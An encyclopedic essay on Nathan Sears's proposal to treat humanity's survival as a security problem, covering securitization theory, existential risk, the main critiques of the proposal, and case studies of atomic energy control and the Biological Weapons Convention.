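# Nathan Sears's "Existential Security" and the case for treating human survival as a security problem

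## Background: what "security" means and how an issue becomes a security issue

Existential security is a proposed framework for security policy that aims to ensure the survival of humankind as a whole, whereas most security policy has a narrower aim, usually the survival of a state. In *Existential Security*, Nathan Alexander Sears (2020) argued that the narrower aim is no longer enough, because humans can now create dangers that could bring down civilization everywhere or end the species. His proposal rests on a particular account of what "security" means. Since the 1980s, scholars of international relations have disagreed about whom the term should cover and whether calling something a security problem makes it easier or harder to solve.

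Sears was a Canadian scholar of international relations. He taught in Quito for four years before starting a doctorate at the University of Toronto, and spent a year of it as a Cadieux-Léger fellow at Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. He defended his dissertation in October 2022. On 15 March 2023, at the International Studies Association's conference in Montreal, he presented his theory of why great powers fail to act on threats to humanity. In *Two meetings* (2023), Scott Janzwood remembered hearing the same ideas in the first week of Sears's doctorate, when they "were just starting to take shape". On 16 March, a fire in Old Montreal killed Sears, who was 35, and six other people, as CTV News reported in *Seven lives lost*. In *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, their introduction to a memorial forum in the journal Global Policy, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023)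 noted that his 2020 article was still the most cited in the journal's series for early-career researchers.

### National security and human security

*What is human security?* describes the traditional goal of national security as defending the state from external threats. Security scholars call whatever a policy is supposed to keep in existence its "referent object", which in national security is the state. The threat is usually another state, and the usual means of defense are armies and alliances. Survival in this sense means only that the sovereign state continues to exist. East Germany did not survive 1990 by this standard, although nearly all of its citizens lived on.

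Human security is concerned with protecting the individual person rather than the state. Gasper's *Human Security* (2020) recounts how the economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the idea in the 1994 Human Development Report. In the report's second chapter, *New dimensions of human security*, the UN Development Programme complained that governments had thought about territory and weapons and forgotten what ordinary people were afraid of. Its field offices asked people what made them feel secure. A shoe-mender in Thailand felt secure when the children had enough to eat, and a schoolgirl in Ghana said she would feel secure when she could walk the streets at night without being raped. The chapter defines human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden and hurtful disruptions to daily life, at home, at work or in the community. It sorts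 the threats into seven categories: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political.

Governments and scholars have since disagreed about how much of this to keep. Gasper distinguishes a narrow "Canadian" version, which covers only violent threats to people's bodies and sometimes their property, from a broad "Japanese" or "U.N." version closer to the original. In 2012 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreed understanding of the concept that is closer to the broad version.

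Even the broad version of security, which was presented as relevant to people everywhere, had little to offer on dangers that could kill everyone at once. The United Nations chapter dismissed the fear of nuclear war, claiming that the prospect of "collective suicide" by nuclear weapons "was always exaggerated" and that the real global danger was poverty spilling across borders. That was understandable just after the Cold War, but it left one of the gaps that Sears addressed.

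### How an issue becomes a security issue

Analysts of both national and human security treat insecurity as a fact about the world that they can find and measure. In the 1990s, a group of scholars who became known as the Copenhagen School asked instead what happens when somebody *calls* something a security problem. Ole Wæver gave the first full answer in a 1995 book chapter, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it into a general theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

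Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes the scale on which the 1998 book places issues. Non-political issues are at one end, and neither politicians nor the public take much interest in them. An issue becomes politicized when it enters public policy, so that governments have to decide about it and spend money on it, and people argue about it under the normal rules. The last step, called "securitization", happens when people come to accept the issue as an urgent threat to survival, which takes it outside those rules.

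Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, typically someone with authority such as a minister or a general, publicly claims that something threatens the existence of a referent object. The actor uses this claim to ask for extraordinary measures that ordinary procedure would forbid or delay, such as emergency powers, secrecy, or the suspension of rights. This is only a securitizing move until the relevant audience accepts the claim. That audience may be an electorate, a parliament, or, in a closed regime, a small circle of officials. Only once it accepts the claim can elites break the normal rules and put emergency measures into effect, according to the website E-International Relations.

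In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver took the underlying idea from the philosophy of language. Saying certain things is also a way of doing them, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." In the same way, an official who says "security" claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop a development. Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. The later insistence on an audience makes the theory less cynical and more useful, because it allows the claim to fail. Wæver had already described one such failure. He argued that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 when their own elites stopped believing in the call to restore order and nobody at the center would issue it.

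South Africa in 1993 illustrates the sequence. According to the UN chapter, 10,000 people died on the roads that year, three times as many as died in political violence. Suppose a minister tells the country that the political killings will wreck the negotiations to end apartheid, and the state along with them. That is a claim about survival. If the minister then asks for troops in the townships and detention without trial, many listeners will go along, as they did when the government declared states of emergency over unrest in the 1980s. The same speech about traffic would not persuade them, despite the higher toll, because crashes have no enemy behind them and don't threaten the state's existence, and everyone already knows the remedies, which are speed limits and better roads. Road deaths therefore stay politicized. The UN chapter lists both harms under "personal security", an example of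 how much more human security covers than the Copenhagen School's use of the word "security".

The size of a harm does not decide whether it becomes a security issue. Wæver's test was whether a development could undercut the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". Securitization theory also does not require the danger to be real. An actor can securitize a threat that does not exist, and an accurate warning can fail because the audience does not accept it. For most purposes this is a strength of the theory, since it lets a scholar study the politics of a threat without first settling the science. It becomes awkward when the threat is human extinction, because most of what people want to know then is whether the warning is true.

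### Wæver's case for less security

By the time Wæver wrote, many scholars and activists wanted "security" to cover the environment, welfare, migration and more. He thought they assumed that security is good and that more of it is better. He disagreed with both assumptions, for reasons that apply with some force to any plan for securing humankind.

Part of his argument was a conceptual objection to multiplying the things that security protects. He accepted a wider list of dangers. An economic collapse, for example, could be a security problem for a state if it threatened the state's independence. But "as concepts, neither individual security nor international security exist," he wrote. He meant that state security has a literature and a settled body of practice, while talk of other kinds of security gets its force from that tradition and has little content of its own. If every need of every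 individual counts, then everything is potentially a security problem and the word no longer distinguishes some problems from others. He was criticizing the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, but the same objection applies to the UN's seven categories of human security.

This objection to new referent objects is weaker than it sounds, because it is a claim about history and traditions can grow. Wæver made an exception for societies, whose survival he tied to their identity, as a state's is tied to its sovereignty. But he also saw that, while a state has officials who can speak for it, society never speaks and "is only there to be spoken for", so anyone can claim to be its voice. Humankind has no officials either, so it raises the same difficulty.

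The other part of the argument was political, and it holds up better. Calling something a security problem gives power to whoever can declare the emergency. Wæver's main evidence came from Cold War Europe, where communist governments treated almost any social contact with the West as a threat to the system's survival and used that as a pretext to crush it. In his reading, Western supporters of détente made progress by narrowing what those governments could plausibly call a threat. He summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

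In Wæver's usage, people are insecure when they have a security problem and no response to it, and secure when they still have the problem but have some response. The Copenhagen School generally prefers a third condition, in which ordinary bargaining can handle the issue and nobody needs to think of it in terms of security. It calls moving an issue into that condition "desecuritization."

Wæver applied the argument to environmental security. He agreed with Buzan that the security label mobilizes people, and he accepted that environmental damage might be large enough to require this. But he noted that pollution is mostly unintended, while security thinking developed around hostile intent. Richard Moss had pointed out that the label encourages a centralized state response, which suits an invasion but not most environmental problems. Daniel Deudney had warned that it encourages thinking in terms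 of "us" and "them", and Wæver added that people who look for threats abroad tend to overlook their own contribution to the problem. He preferred Buzan's alternative of treating the environment as part of economics and making producers and consumers account for the costs of the damage they do.

These were forecasts about a label that was then fairly new, and Wæver worded them as tendencies. He also said less about what to do if the ordinary politics he favored proved too slow, which is the worry that leads most people to use the word "security".

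### From states to humankind: macrosecuritization

Early securitization theory dealt mostly with the "middle level" of world politics, where states and nations confront one another. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) gives two reasons. Collective political units easily cast each other as threats, and a securitizing actor has trouble finding an audience at the level of the individual or of the whole international system. A president who says that a neighbor threatens the nation can address the nation, but someone who says that a technology threatens humanity has no comparable public, and there is no world government that could act if the public agreed.

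In the 2009 article they concluded that they had missed something between the middle level and the top. They called it macrosecuritization, which is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or all of humanity. Macrosecuritizations organize smaller securitizations. During the Cold War, governments on either side could present a civil war in a distant country as one front in the defense of the free world or of socialism, and local actors could use the same framing for their own ends. Climate change can work in a similar way. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show how the planetary threat shapes people's view of the ice sheet, both as a danger to coasts thousands of miles away and as something in danger itself.

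The Cold War was macrosecuritization against an enemy, in which each side defended a very large "us" against a very large "them". With climate change, the referent object can be everyone, and the threat is a physical process that people themselves started. Only the second kind of macrosecuritization fits what Sears wanted, and he spent his dissertation on why it so often fails. Since his death, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) has applied the concept to the adoption of the atomic bomb.

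### Existential risk, and two meanings of "existential security"

Sears was concerned with dangers described in a separate literature, which had roots in philosophy and little contact with security studies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) quotes his later definition, which covers hazards that threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

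The second half of Bostrom's definition covers futures in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. Sears wrote instead of "anthropogenic existential threats", dangers of human origin that could cause at least the collapse of civilization and at most human extinction. This category leaves out asteroids, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk. It includes a nuclear war that destroyed modern civilization, even if the survivors' descendants fully recovered. Bostrom's definition excludes such a war because the loss is not permanent.

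The phrase "existential security" also has two meanings, and the better-known one is probably the philosopher Toby Ord's. In *The Precipice* (2020), published in the same year as Sears's article, Ord used it for a condition that humanity might reach. The entry *Existential security* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". Reaching this state is the first stage of Ord's plan for the long-term future. In that stage, humanity reduces the most pressing risks and then puts safeguards in place that all but eliminate existential risk for good. Next, in what he calls the long reflection, people work out what they want the future to be, and then they try to achieve it.

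For Sears, existential security is a way of making policy, with humankind as its referent object and states and global institutions as its main actors. This framework and Ord's condition can each exist without the other. A government could adopt the framework and still be far from Ord's condition. Humanity could also, in principle, reach that condition through treaties and routine safety regulation without anyone declaring an emergency, which is roughly what Wæver would have wanted. Later writers do not always keep the framework and the condition separate. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, introduces the phrase as the name of Sears's framework and within a few lines also uses it for "a state of 'high security'" against threats to humanity.

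## Sears's proposal and the objections to it

The argument of Sears's 2020 article fits into four lines:

1. Humankind faces a growing range of dangers of its own making that could bring down civilization or end the species.
2. Security means protecting some referent object from threats to its survival, so these dangers are security problems.
3. The two established frameworks, human security and national security, deal with them badly, and national security can make them worse.
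4. Security policy therefore needs another framework, with humankind as its referent object.

Sears's critics mostly dispute what follows from calling the dangers security problems, and have said little against the claim that the dangers are growing. Sears thought treating them as security problems was straightforward. Hobson and Corry, who replied to him in the memorial forum, quote his view that the logic of protecting something from threats to its survival is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". If so, reasoning that applies to a state also applies to a species.

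"Security problem" can mean a threat to survival or a problem that calls for emergency measures. An engineered pandemic that could kill everyone plainly fits the first meaning, but it doesn't follow that governments should respond with emergency powers and secrecy rather than by licensing and inspecting laboratories. Sears ruled out two rival kinds of security policy, but not the ordinary politics that Wæver preferred. His case for preferring security policy therefore rests on a judgment about how governments behave. According to Hobson and Corry, he expected the language of security to give these dangers an importance and urgency that they now lack. That prediction may be right, but it could fail even if every definition in the article is sound.

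### Nuclear deterrence in three frames

A wargame about a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan makes the case against the older frameworks easier to judge. Lewis-Jones, a doctoral researcher at Cardiff University who applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons, cites the game. Teams from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology played it 15 times, and three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

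Sears claims that treating security as a national matter can worsen a danger to humanity, and nuclear planning in the United States and China fits this claim. An American planner wants Beijing to believe that the United States would retaliate against a nuclear attack. A Chinese planner worries that American conventional weapons could destroy China's nuclear forces, and so has reason to want more nuclear weapons, or to want them ready to launch sooner. Each planner's efforts to protect one country alarm the other, and a conventional strike on a command post can then look like the start of a nuclear war. Although neither planner has made a mistake by the standards of national security, together they have made everyone less safe.

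Human security starts from the harm nuclear weapons do to people. In an undated draft, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones connects it with efforts to strip nuclear weapons of their value and legitimacy, which he thinks have failed to make the nuclear powers disarm. The framework gives strong grounds for objecting to the use of even one bomb. But it treats harm as the sum of harms to individuals, so it gives no particular reason to treat the death of everyone as a different kind of problem from the deaths of a great many.

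For existential security, the decisive danger is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. In the draft, Lewis-Jones says that nobody can speak of existential security in nuclear matters until that possibility is gone. This standard is hard for deterrence to meet, because a run of peaceful years does not remove the possibility. If, for illustration, the chance of a general nuclear war is 1 in 200 each year, the risk over a four-year presidential term is about 2 percent, which a president might accept to hold off an enemy, but the risk over a century is about 39 percent.

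The test is lenient in that the great powers could pass it by cutting their arsenals until no war could cause a nuclear winter, even if the remaining weapons could still kill millions of people. Lewis-Jones accepts that deep arms control might therefore be enough, though he thinks existential security probably requires abolition. An advocate of human security would consider the remaining weapons a failure.

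Choosing humankind as the referent object does not settle whether deterrence is a good idea, either. Someone who believes nuclear weapons have prevented a third world war can defend them in humanity's name, and the argument is then about how likely such a war is with and without them. Both sides of that argument assume that survival should be the goal of nuclear politics. Considine (2025) questions this assumption in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, pointing out that in the thermonuclear age survival has come to rest on the threat of total annihilation.

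### Weapons that outgrew the state

Sears explained his deeper reasons for distrusting national security in a companion paper, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, published in the Journal of Global Security Studies in 2021. According to the theory he used, historical security materialism, the destructive capacities available in a given period, or "forces of destruction", determine which methods of protection can work and which political units and security doctrines are viable. For example, once artillery could knock down a town's walls, the town could no longer keep itself safe by building them, and larger states that could pay for armies and modern fortresses had the advantage.

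Sears's vocabulary recalls Marx, who argued that the forces of production outgrow the social order around them. Sears saw a similar "contradiction" in the present. Humans can now destroy civilization everywhere, but they still rely on war, military force and the balance of power for protection. They live in nation-states with no government above them, and each state follows the doctrine that it must look after itself. A balance of power may stop one country from conquering another, but it cannot stop the soot from a war between them from ruining a third country's harvest. Sears called this condition "survival interdependence" and concluded that security is now better understood as the survival of humanity.

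Others had reached much the same conclusion about nuclear weapons long before Sears. Hobson and Corry trace it to the "nuclear realists" of the early Cold War, among them Bertrand Russell and the political scientist John Herz. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, complained in 1961 that people still thought of nuclear death as only a larger amount of the old kind of destruction. Sears extended the reasoning to a range of dangers, some of which the theory fits slightly less well. "Forces of destruction" describes a warhead better than a coal-fired power station, and nobody expected the balance of power to protect the climate.

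Another objection is that showing an arrangement no longer protects people does not show that anything will replace it. Hobson and Corry, who press this point, suspect that Sears's framework treats security as already detached from the nation-state because the world needs it to be. They ask whether national security is really obsolete in the face of existential risk "or do we only wish it to be so". Larger states absorbed many of the walled towns, often by force, but nothing outside humankind can do that to the nation-state.

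### Who counts as humanity

If humankind is the referent object, somebody has to define it. People who distinguished humans from nature have in the past classed some groups as part of nature, as "savages", and Hobson and Corry think anyone who proposes to secure humanity should reckon with that history. Even a definition that includes everybody presents humans as one vulnerable population, and so hides how unequally they create the dangers and suffer from them. Climate change threatens both a coal magnate and a subsistence farmer on a flood plain, but the magnate does more to cause it and the farmer is more exposed to it.

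Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related complaint about the study of existential risk. They argue that the field's dominant approach rests on three minority views: transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the greatest possible sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. When Ord writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety and then take time to think, Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is. Transhumanists see slowing down technology as a danger, while many other people see it as a remedy.

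Sears avoids part of this objection because he defined his subject by collapse and extinction and left out humanity's "potential". Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and they recommend studying it separately from the question of which futures are good. People are more likely to disagree about the collapse of civilization. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they see no reason why people who care most about freedom or equality should agree. Sears can answer this more easily than Ord can, because a collapse of modern civilization would presumably kill a great many people, which is bad on almost any view.

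Sears voiced his own doubts about "humanity" before either pair of critics published theirs. In *Nathan Sears*, Haydn Belfield (2023), a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes him from September 2020, a few months after the article came out. Belfield recalls that Sears had been reading an essay by Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury on white visions of the apocalypse. Sears noticed that his bibliographies were full of "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He also worried that a field so concerned with the far future could overlook indigenous societies that already have to survive the threat of genocide and disappearance. He said his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" to create a single humanity. Communities might rank the threats differently and imagine different responses, so he thought that treating existential risk as a global priority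 "demands a truly global discussion".

This is a large concession because a global discussion takes time, and much of the appeal of calling something a "security" problem is the prospect of a fast response. If different communities are to decide which dangers come first, the framework cannot also give governments a ready-made list of emergencies. Cremer and Kemp favor deliberative democratic processes for such choices. Sears said a discussion was needed but did not say what should happen if it ended in disagreement.

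### Risks have no natural limit

Hobson and Corry accuse Sears, and the study of existential risk generally, of blurring threats and risks. A missile on its launcher is a threat, because anyone can trace how it would do harm. The knowledge of how to build one is closer to what they call a risk, a condition that makes some future harm possible. The difference matters because emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, while measures against risks have no such endpoint, since the conditions for future harm never run out. For example, a government that wants to rule out an engineered pandemic might begin by watching people who order certain materials, then everyone who could learn the methods, and then the journals that publish them.

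Both pairs of critics point to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a warning. Bostrom considered whether a future technology might make civilization very easy to destroy, and discussed pervasive surveillance and preventive policing as protection. Cremer and Kemp reply that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Hobson and Corry think that Sears, by replacing the state with humanity and threats with risks, pointed toward a politics of security that could spread into everything.

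Calling these dangers threats, as Sears did, doesn't resolve the objection, because his definition covers anything that "could" cause collapse or extinction, which is a broad category. The objection has little force against a plan to dismantle existing warheads, whose effects are well understood, but much more against emergency powers over a technology that nobody has built yet. Sears meant his framework to cover both kinds of danger.

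Lewis-Jones has looked for a limit in the work of Rita Floyd, a security theorist who adapts the ethics of war to ask when securitization is just. Floyd allows extraordinary measures only against a threat that really exists, whatever an audience believes. In his draft, Lewis-Jones grants that protecting humanity from nuclear war may turn out to be a matter of risk in Corry's sense, but argues that it could still be morally required, given the harm a major nuclear war would cause. Floyd's condition would at least rule out emergencies that leaders invent, but it is less helpful when well-informed people disagree about whether the threat is real.

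### From the state to the planet

Hobson and Corry base their doubts about Sears's "unchanged" logic on the history of the concept. Wæver was describing how security worked in a particular setting. From about 1940, above all in the United States, institutions of "national security" replaced ministries of war, and the language they used was tied to ideas of sovereignty and enemies. Applying that language to the planet may bring those ideas with it. In the worst case, Hobson and Corry write, the planetary version "smuggles in" the assumption of a global state.

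Later work on nuclear weapons partly supports these objections. Since humanity has no government to act for it, Lewis-Jones proposes in his draft that a supranational body, probably the United Nations Security Council, take control of thermonuclear weapons. In his 2025 article, he also reports the international relations scholar Campbell Craig's case for a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war.

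But the same article describes an alternative from Deudney, in which states bind one another through strict arms control without forming a world state. Deudney thinks states are far more likely to agree to verified mutual reductions than to create a central body with decisive military power. If he is right, states could pursue a planetary goal without a world government. His plan would have radical effects, but it relies on negotiated restraint and inspection, which are closer to Wæver's ordinary politics than to emergency measures.

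### Acting in humanity's name

The most worrying objection for a supporter of Sears is about power. Hobson and Corry draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides that normal rules no longer apply. This is Wæver's warning on a planetary scale, since every declaration of an emergency for humanity comes from a particular government or group with its own interests. Liberal states have already justified wars and interventions as securing human life. Hobson and Corry fear that, in practice, a "global security elite" would pursue existential security through the existing international hierarchy and extend that hierarchy.

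In another paper, Sears asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity. He assessed eight leading powers on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence and found three that do: the United States, Russia and China, according to the abstract in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He gave these states a special responsibility and discussed how they might manage existential threats together. This finding poses a difficulty for his proposal, because the governments with the most power to act for humanity are also the ones that most endanger it.

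Cremer and Kemp give historical evidence for this worry. They call governments' tendency to respond to a crisis by reasserting their own authority the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its provisions still underpin much of American surveillance. Nuclear weapons had a deeper effect, as the possibility of sudden war served to justify giving the president sole power to order a launch, and officials built up unprecedented secrecy around the arsenal. Cremer and Kemp judge that this left the country less democratic and not necessarily safer. They also cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster. This is a correlation, and countries that give their leaders such powers may differ in other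 ways that raise the death toll.

The American record also counts against national security, the approach Sears wanted to replace, because officials justified launch authority and secrecy by the need to protect the United States from the Soviet Union. There is much less experience of governments taking emergency powers for humanity's sake. Still, the same governments and many of the same agencies would have to carry out a policy of existential security, and changing the referent object from the nation to humanity would not by itself change how they act.

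According to Lewis-Jones, Sears acknowledged in the 2020 article that security for the species could require significant sacrifices. Belfield remembers a long debate about the promise and dangers of securitization when Sears presented the work remotely to the Cambridge center in May 2020. Someone at the center later drafted a paper disagreeing with Sears.

### Existential security as a national interest

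Lewis-Jones concludes that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national security. In theory this should be easy, since a nuclear winter would destroy states along with everyone else. Belfield similarly writes that "existential security is national security".

To explain why nuclear states do not act accordingly, Lewis-Jones uses "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Building on work by the political scientists Jennifer Mitzen and Brent Steele, he argues that states can grow attached to dangerous routines because the routines confirm their identity. NATO, for example, has declared that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Disarmament would threaten that self-image even if it made NATO's members safer. He also thinks that threatening to destroy cities contradicts what liberal states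 believe about themselves at home, so reformers could present disarmament as a return to those beliefs. Internationally, he wants the great powers to keep their standing but seek safety together with their rivals, an arrangement known as "common security".

Lewis-Jones's diagnosis rests on the doubtful inference that nuclear states cannot be pursuing survival, because deterrence puts their survival at risk. A government can knowingly accept a small chance of annihilation to reduce what it sees as a larger chance of conquest, and still be trying to survive. Identity may well help to keep deterrence in place, but the danger of the policy is not enough to prove that it does.

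A shared interest in survival also does not settle what a state should do while its rival is armed. Washington and Moscow could both prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still refuse to disarm, each fearing that the other would cheat. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but their countries continued to rely on deterrence. Lewis-Jones explains the underlying difficulty by citing the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's view that nations will not sacrifice what they take to be their own survival for the survival of mankind.

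## Why great powers fail to act on threats to humanity

Niebuhr's rule has apparent exceptions. States have banned biological weapons and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, yet nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gas emissions have outlasted decades of warnings at least as grave. Sears tried to explain the difference in his doctoral dissertation. Nuclear weapons first drew him to the question, as Gunitsky (2026), a member of his doctoral committee, recalls in *We’re all going to die?*

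Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which states are warned of a threat to humanity's survival but do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". The warning has to come from someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the subject, who also proposes extraordinary action to remove the threat.

### Two stories about the same danger

In Sears's theory, the success of a warning about a threat to humanity depends on the great powers, because there is no world government to act on it. They are the warning's main audience and have most of the means to respond. Convincing one of them is not enough, because each wants to know that its rivals will hold back too.

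Within each great power, two accounts of the danger compete. In humanity securitization, the technology or hazard is a threat to everyone, and the remedy is mutual restraint. In national securitization, the threat is a rival, and the remedy is to stay ahead of it. The same evidence supports both accounts. A physicist who convinces a president that one bomb can destroy a city gives him a reason to want international control, but also an equally good reason to make sure the Soviet Union never has more bombs than the United States.

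Sears named three variables that affect whether great powers act on threats to humanity. The first is the stability of the distribution of power, since a state that expects the ranking to change has more to fear from accepting limits on itself. The second is the power and interests of domestic actors, such as an army or an industry that would lose by restraint. The third is what leaders believe about threats. Gunitsky's distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain why they have little evidence to base those beliefs on. The odds of a risk can be estimated from past cases, while uncertainty means there are no such cases. He thinks existential threats are uncertain in this sense, so any percentage attached to them expresses somebody's confidence.

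The theory also needs a rule for deciding which states are great powers. Sears used the capacity to destroy humanity, the same test he had used to single out the United States, Russia and China. Three of the other five powers he assessed, Britain, France and India, also have nuclear weapons, so the result depends on how many warheads it takes to endanger humanity, which is hard to settle. The rule also fits the present better than 1946, when the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no state could have ended civilization, so "great power" has to keep its ordinary meaning for that period.

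### Ten warnings

Sears compared ten episodes in which people warned of a threat to humanity. He classed four as at least partial successes:

- the spread of nuclear weapons to more states
- biological weapons
- the hole in the ozone layer
- nuclear winter

The other six were failures:

- international control of atomic energy
- global warming
- the prohibition of nuclear weapons
- biodiversity loss
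- the climate emergency
- artificial intelligence

He then studied three episodes closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

The ten episodes cover only six hazards, so they are weaker evidence than ten separate cases would be. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Great powers acted in some of the nuclear episodes but not in others, which suggests a simpler explanation than Sears's. Perhaps great powers agree to protect humanity when they have to give up little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 called for the states that already had the bomb to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, and for nearly all other states to do without it. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons would require the nuclear states to give them up, and none of them has joined.

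### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

The warnings began during the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, so that the allies could agree on how to control it. Churchill was hostile, and that September the two leaders decided to keep the bomb secret and to look into Bohr's activities.

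The idea of international control came back quickly after Hiroshima. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to work toward eliminating atomic weapons. In March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the most dangerous plants itself. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the years 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and found that radical schemes of this kind can get broad support.

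Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the American plan to the commission in June. Under it, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

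All three of Sears's variables point toward failure here. The war had left Germany and Japan no longer great powers and had exhausted Britain, and the American monopoly on the bomb would end at some unknown date. That gave Washington a reason to hold on to its advantage and Moscow a reason to hurry to build its own bomb. The American scientists who favored international control had worked in secret for the army and could not make their case in public until August 1945, while Soviet scientists could not do so at all. As for the leaders, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary of the 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control. Stalin seems never to have considered it.

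When all the variables predict the same outcome, though, one case cannot show which of them mattered. The two explanations are also hard to separate. Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", which is a very clear example of humanity securitization, but he was presenting a plan that would have left his own country as the only nuclear power for the time being. Two governments that sincerely put humanity first could still have disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

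### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty, and warned that they could cause global epidemics. The Soviet Union accepted separate negotiations in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

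This time the variables favored action. The superpowers were approaching nuclear parity and already negotiating limits on their missiles, so neither had much reason to think a treaty on biological weapons would change its rank. Biological warfare also had few powerful supporters in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep part of the program, but the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, did not, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued against it to his former colleague Henry Kissinger. Nixon's public reasons for renouncing biological weapons were very close to what Sears meant by humanity securitization.

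But Nixon's government had national reasons too. Biological weapons were slow and unreliable on a battlefield, the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons, and a successful American program might have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. An official who cared about nobody outside the United States could have supported the ban for these reasons alone, so it is hard to say how much the concern for humanity contributed.

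Soviet conduct is harder to reconcile with the theory. Belfield asks whether the Convention should count as a success when the Soviets cheated and built the largest biological weapons program ever, which he describes as the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. The Convention provided for no inspectors. Article 1 also makes cheating easier to hide. As quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*, it bans agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory that grows anthrax can claim to be making vaccines.

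Sears's classification is still partly defensible, because the United States gave up its offensive program and governments no longer openly claim a right to germ weapons. But in his theory, success comes from the great powers agreeing that the threat to humanity takes priority. The Soviet leadership evidently did not agree, since it signed the treaty and then expanded its program. The case is better evidence that great powers can agree on a treaty than that they can agree to put a threat to humanity first.

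### What counts as a failure

Belfield also thinks Sears missed a case. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both sides vulnerable by limiting each to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. If one country could block the other's missiles, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. Belfield calls the treaty an excellent example of great-power cooperation. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

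Sears could reply that missile defense does not belong on his list, because his theory is about warnings made in humanity's name, and the treaty's supporters mostly defended it as a way to keep deterrence stable. But if an episode counts only when somebody has made such a warning, the comparison leaves out cases where states reduced a danger to everyone for national reasons or through routine diplomacy. Those cases are the most likely to count against the claim that national securitization leads to failure.

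An inadequate response is part of what "macrosecuritization failure" means, so such a failure leaves humanity in danger by definition. That national securitization *causes* the failure is an empirical claim that could be false. A reader who confuses the two points may think the theory has proved more than it has.

Part of the explanation is also close to circular. If the great powers are the audience that has to accept a warning, saying that warnings fail when the great powers don't agree with them explains very little. The theory is still testable, because a researcher could score its three variables for each episode before looking at how it ended. If warnings often succeeded when all three were unfavorable, that would be evidence against the theory.

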